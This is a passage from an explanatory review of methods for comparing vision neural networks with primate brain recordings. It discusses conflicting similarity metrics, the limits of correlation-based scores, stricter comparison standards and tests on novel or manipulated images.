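Researchers can choose among many measures, and a network's rank can depend on which one they pick. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues show this in *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment*, which Höfling and colleagues cite as evidence for the same point.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found similar disagreement between measures outside vision benchmarks. It compared networks trained on various tasks with electrode recordings from monkeys. Different measures ranked different networks as most similar to the recordings, and even gave conflicting results on whether a network was closer to the recordings than an altered copy of the neural data was. The score that counts as good also varied with the measure and the dataset.

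Combining measures doesn't remove the problem, because researchers must decide how to weight them. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* examined neural and behavioural results for vision models and found that how the scores are combined can change the conclusions. Classifiers trained with labels have tended to do better on behaviour than networks trained without them, and about equally well on neurons, so giving more weight to behaviour favours classifiers.

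However, The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that many popular measures are closely related and some are essentially identical. If a classifier and a contrastive network tie on two closely related measures, the second tie adds little evidence that they are equally brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* recommends combining different kinds of measures, such as linear prediction, comparisons of similarity patterns and methods that match individual units.

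### Correlation without controlled experiments

A more basic objection is that even a high score is only a correlation. Bowers and colleagues criticise the field in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) for relying on correlations instead of controlled experiments. Höfling and colleagues likewise note that researchers rarely test claims of brain-likeness with experiments that could reveal causes.

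If a brain area responded only to shape and a network only to colour, their responses might still match on ordinary photographs of fruit, because the two features often occur together. Most bananas, for example, are both curved and yellow. To separate shape from colour, an experimenter would need images such as a blue banana and a yellow cube. Another million ordinary photographs might make the score more precise without revealing this difference.

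Schaeffer and colleagues make a related criticism in their 2024 position paper, *Maximizing neural regression scores may not identify good models of the brain*. The results on reverse predictivity suggest one way high scores could mislead. If extra features help the regression, choosing the top scorer may favour networks with many features over networks with the right ones.

These objections apply more strongly to the claim that a high-scoring network works like the brain than to the claim that networks trained without labels can predict neural responses, because the second claim is only about prediction. A contrastive network can predict new IT responses as well as a classifier does even if neither network resembles IT in other ways.

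High scores also don't seem to be arbitrary. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* studied 162 networks and found that those whose dimensions were more widely shared across networks predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. The most likely explanation is that the shared dimensions reflect real structure in the visual world, which the brain has also learned. But these dimensions appeared in networks trained with many different objectives, so if they account for most of the score, it measures something important but is a poor way to distinguish between objectives.

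### How strict should a comparison be?

One reply to the critics is to keep the comparisons but set a better standard. The NeuroAI Turing Test, for example, requires a network to be as similar to a brain as another brain is. The video study shows that the difficulty of meeting this standard depends on how similarity is measured, since the best models met it in almost every area with regression but not with RSA.

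Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of measure. Matching every network unit to exactly one neuron is so strict that it would probably fail even between two monkeys, whose neurons don't correspond one to one. A mapping can also be too flexible. If it predicts one monkey's IT activity as well from V4 activity as from another monkey's IT activity, it can't show that a network resembles IT in particular.

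Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024), in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, argue that a good method should both predict responses accurately and distinguish the target area from others. Their later paper, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), seeks the narrowest set of mappings that can still translate accurately between the same area in different animals, and allows a network only those mappings. It also tests predictions in both directions.

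This is a more principled way to decide how much fitting to allow, and it addresses part of the complaint about flexible regression. It requires recordings from enough individuals to show how much brains differ, and the datasets behind many IT scores include only two monkeys, which is too few. Nothing in the method's design favours labels or self-supervision, so it would be a fair way to compare a matched pair.

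### Testing networks on new kinds of images

Researchers can also make the test harder by changing the pictures. Most benchmarks test on held-out images from the same source as those used for fitting. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* tests the predictions of 38 networks both on familiar kinds of image and on kinds not used to fit the mapping. If a mapping relies on a coincidence in one set of pictures, such as yellow things being curved, it should fail on pictures where that coincidence is absent.

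A network's score on objects may carry over very little to other kinds of image, such as textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped, woven or bumpy. For each of 12 networks, they recorded which features tended to occur together in each picture, grouped the pictures on that basis, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human categories.

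The best result was about 2.7 bits of information out of a possible 5.5. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better (the correlation was −0.17 for the neural score and −0.03 for behaviour). With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. All 12 were ImageNet classifiers, so the study can't show whether self-supervised networks represent textures in a more human-like way.

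A more targeted approach is to create images that expose the differences between models. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They use a network's encoding model of an IT neuron to alter images in the direction predicted to change the neuron's response, and can then check whether the real neuron responds as predicted. This is much closer to the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues want, because the experimenter changes the image and measures the effect.

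The method would suit a comparison between a classifier and a contrastive network with the same architecture, training photographs and score on ordinary photographs. For the same neuron, the classifier's encoding model might predict that a more dog-like muzzle would change the response, while the contrastive network's might predict this effect from a change in the outline of the head. If the neuron consistently responded as only one model predicted, that would be evidence for that model over the other, despite their equal scores on ordinary photographs.
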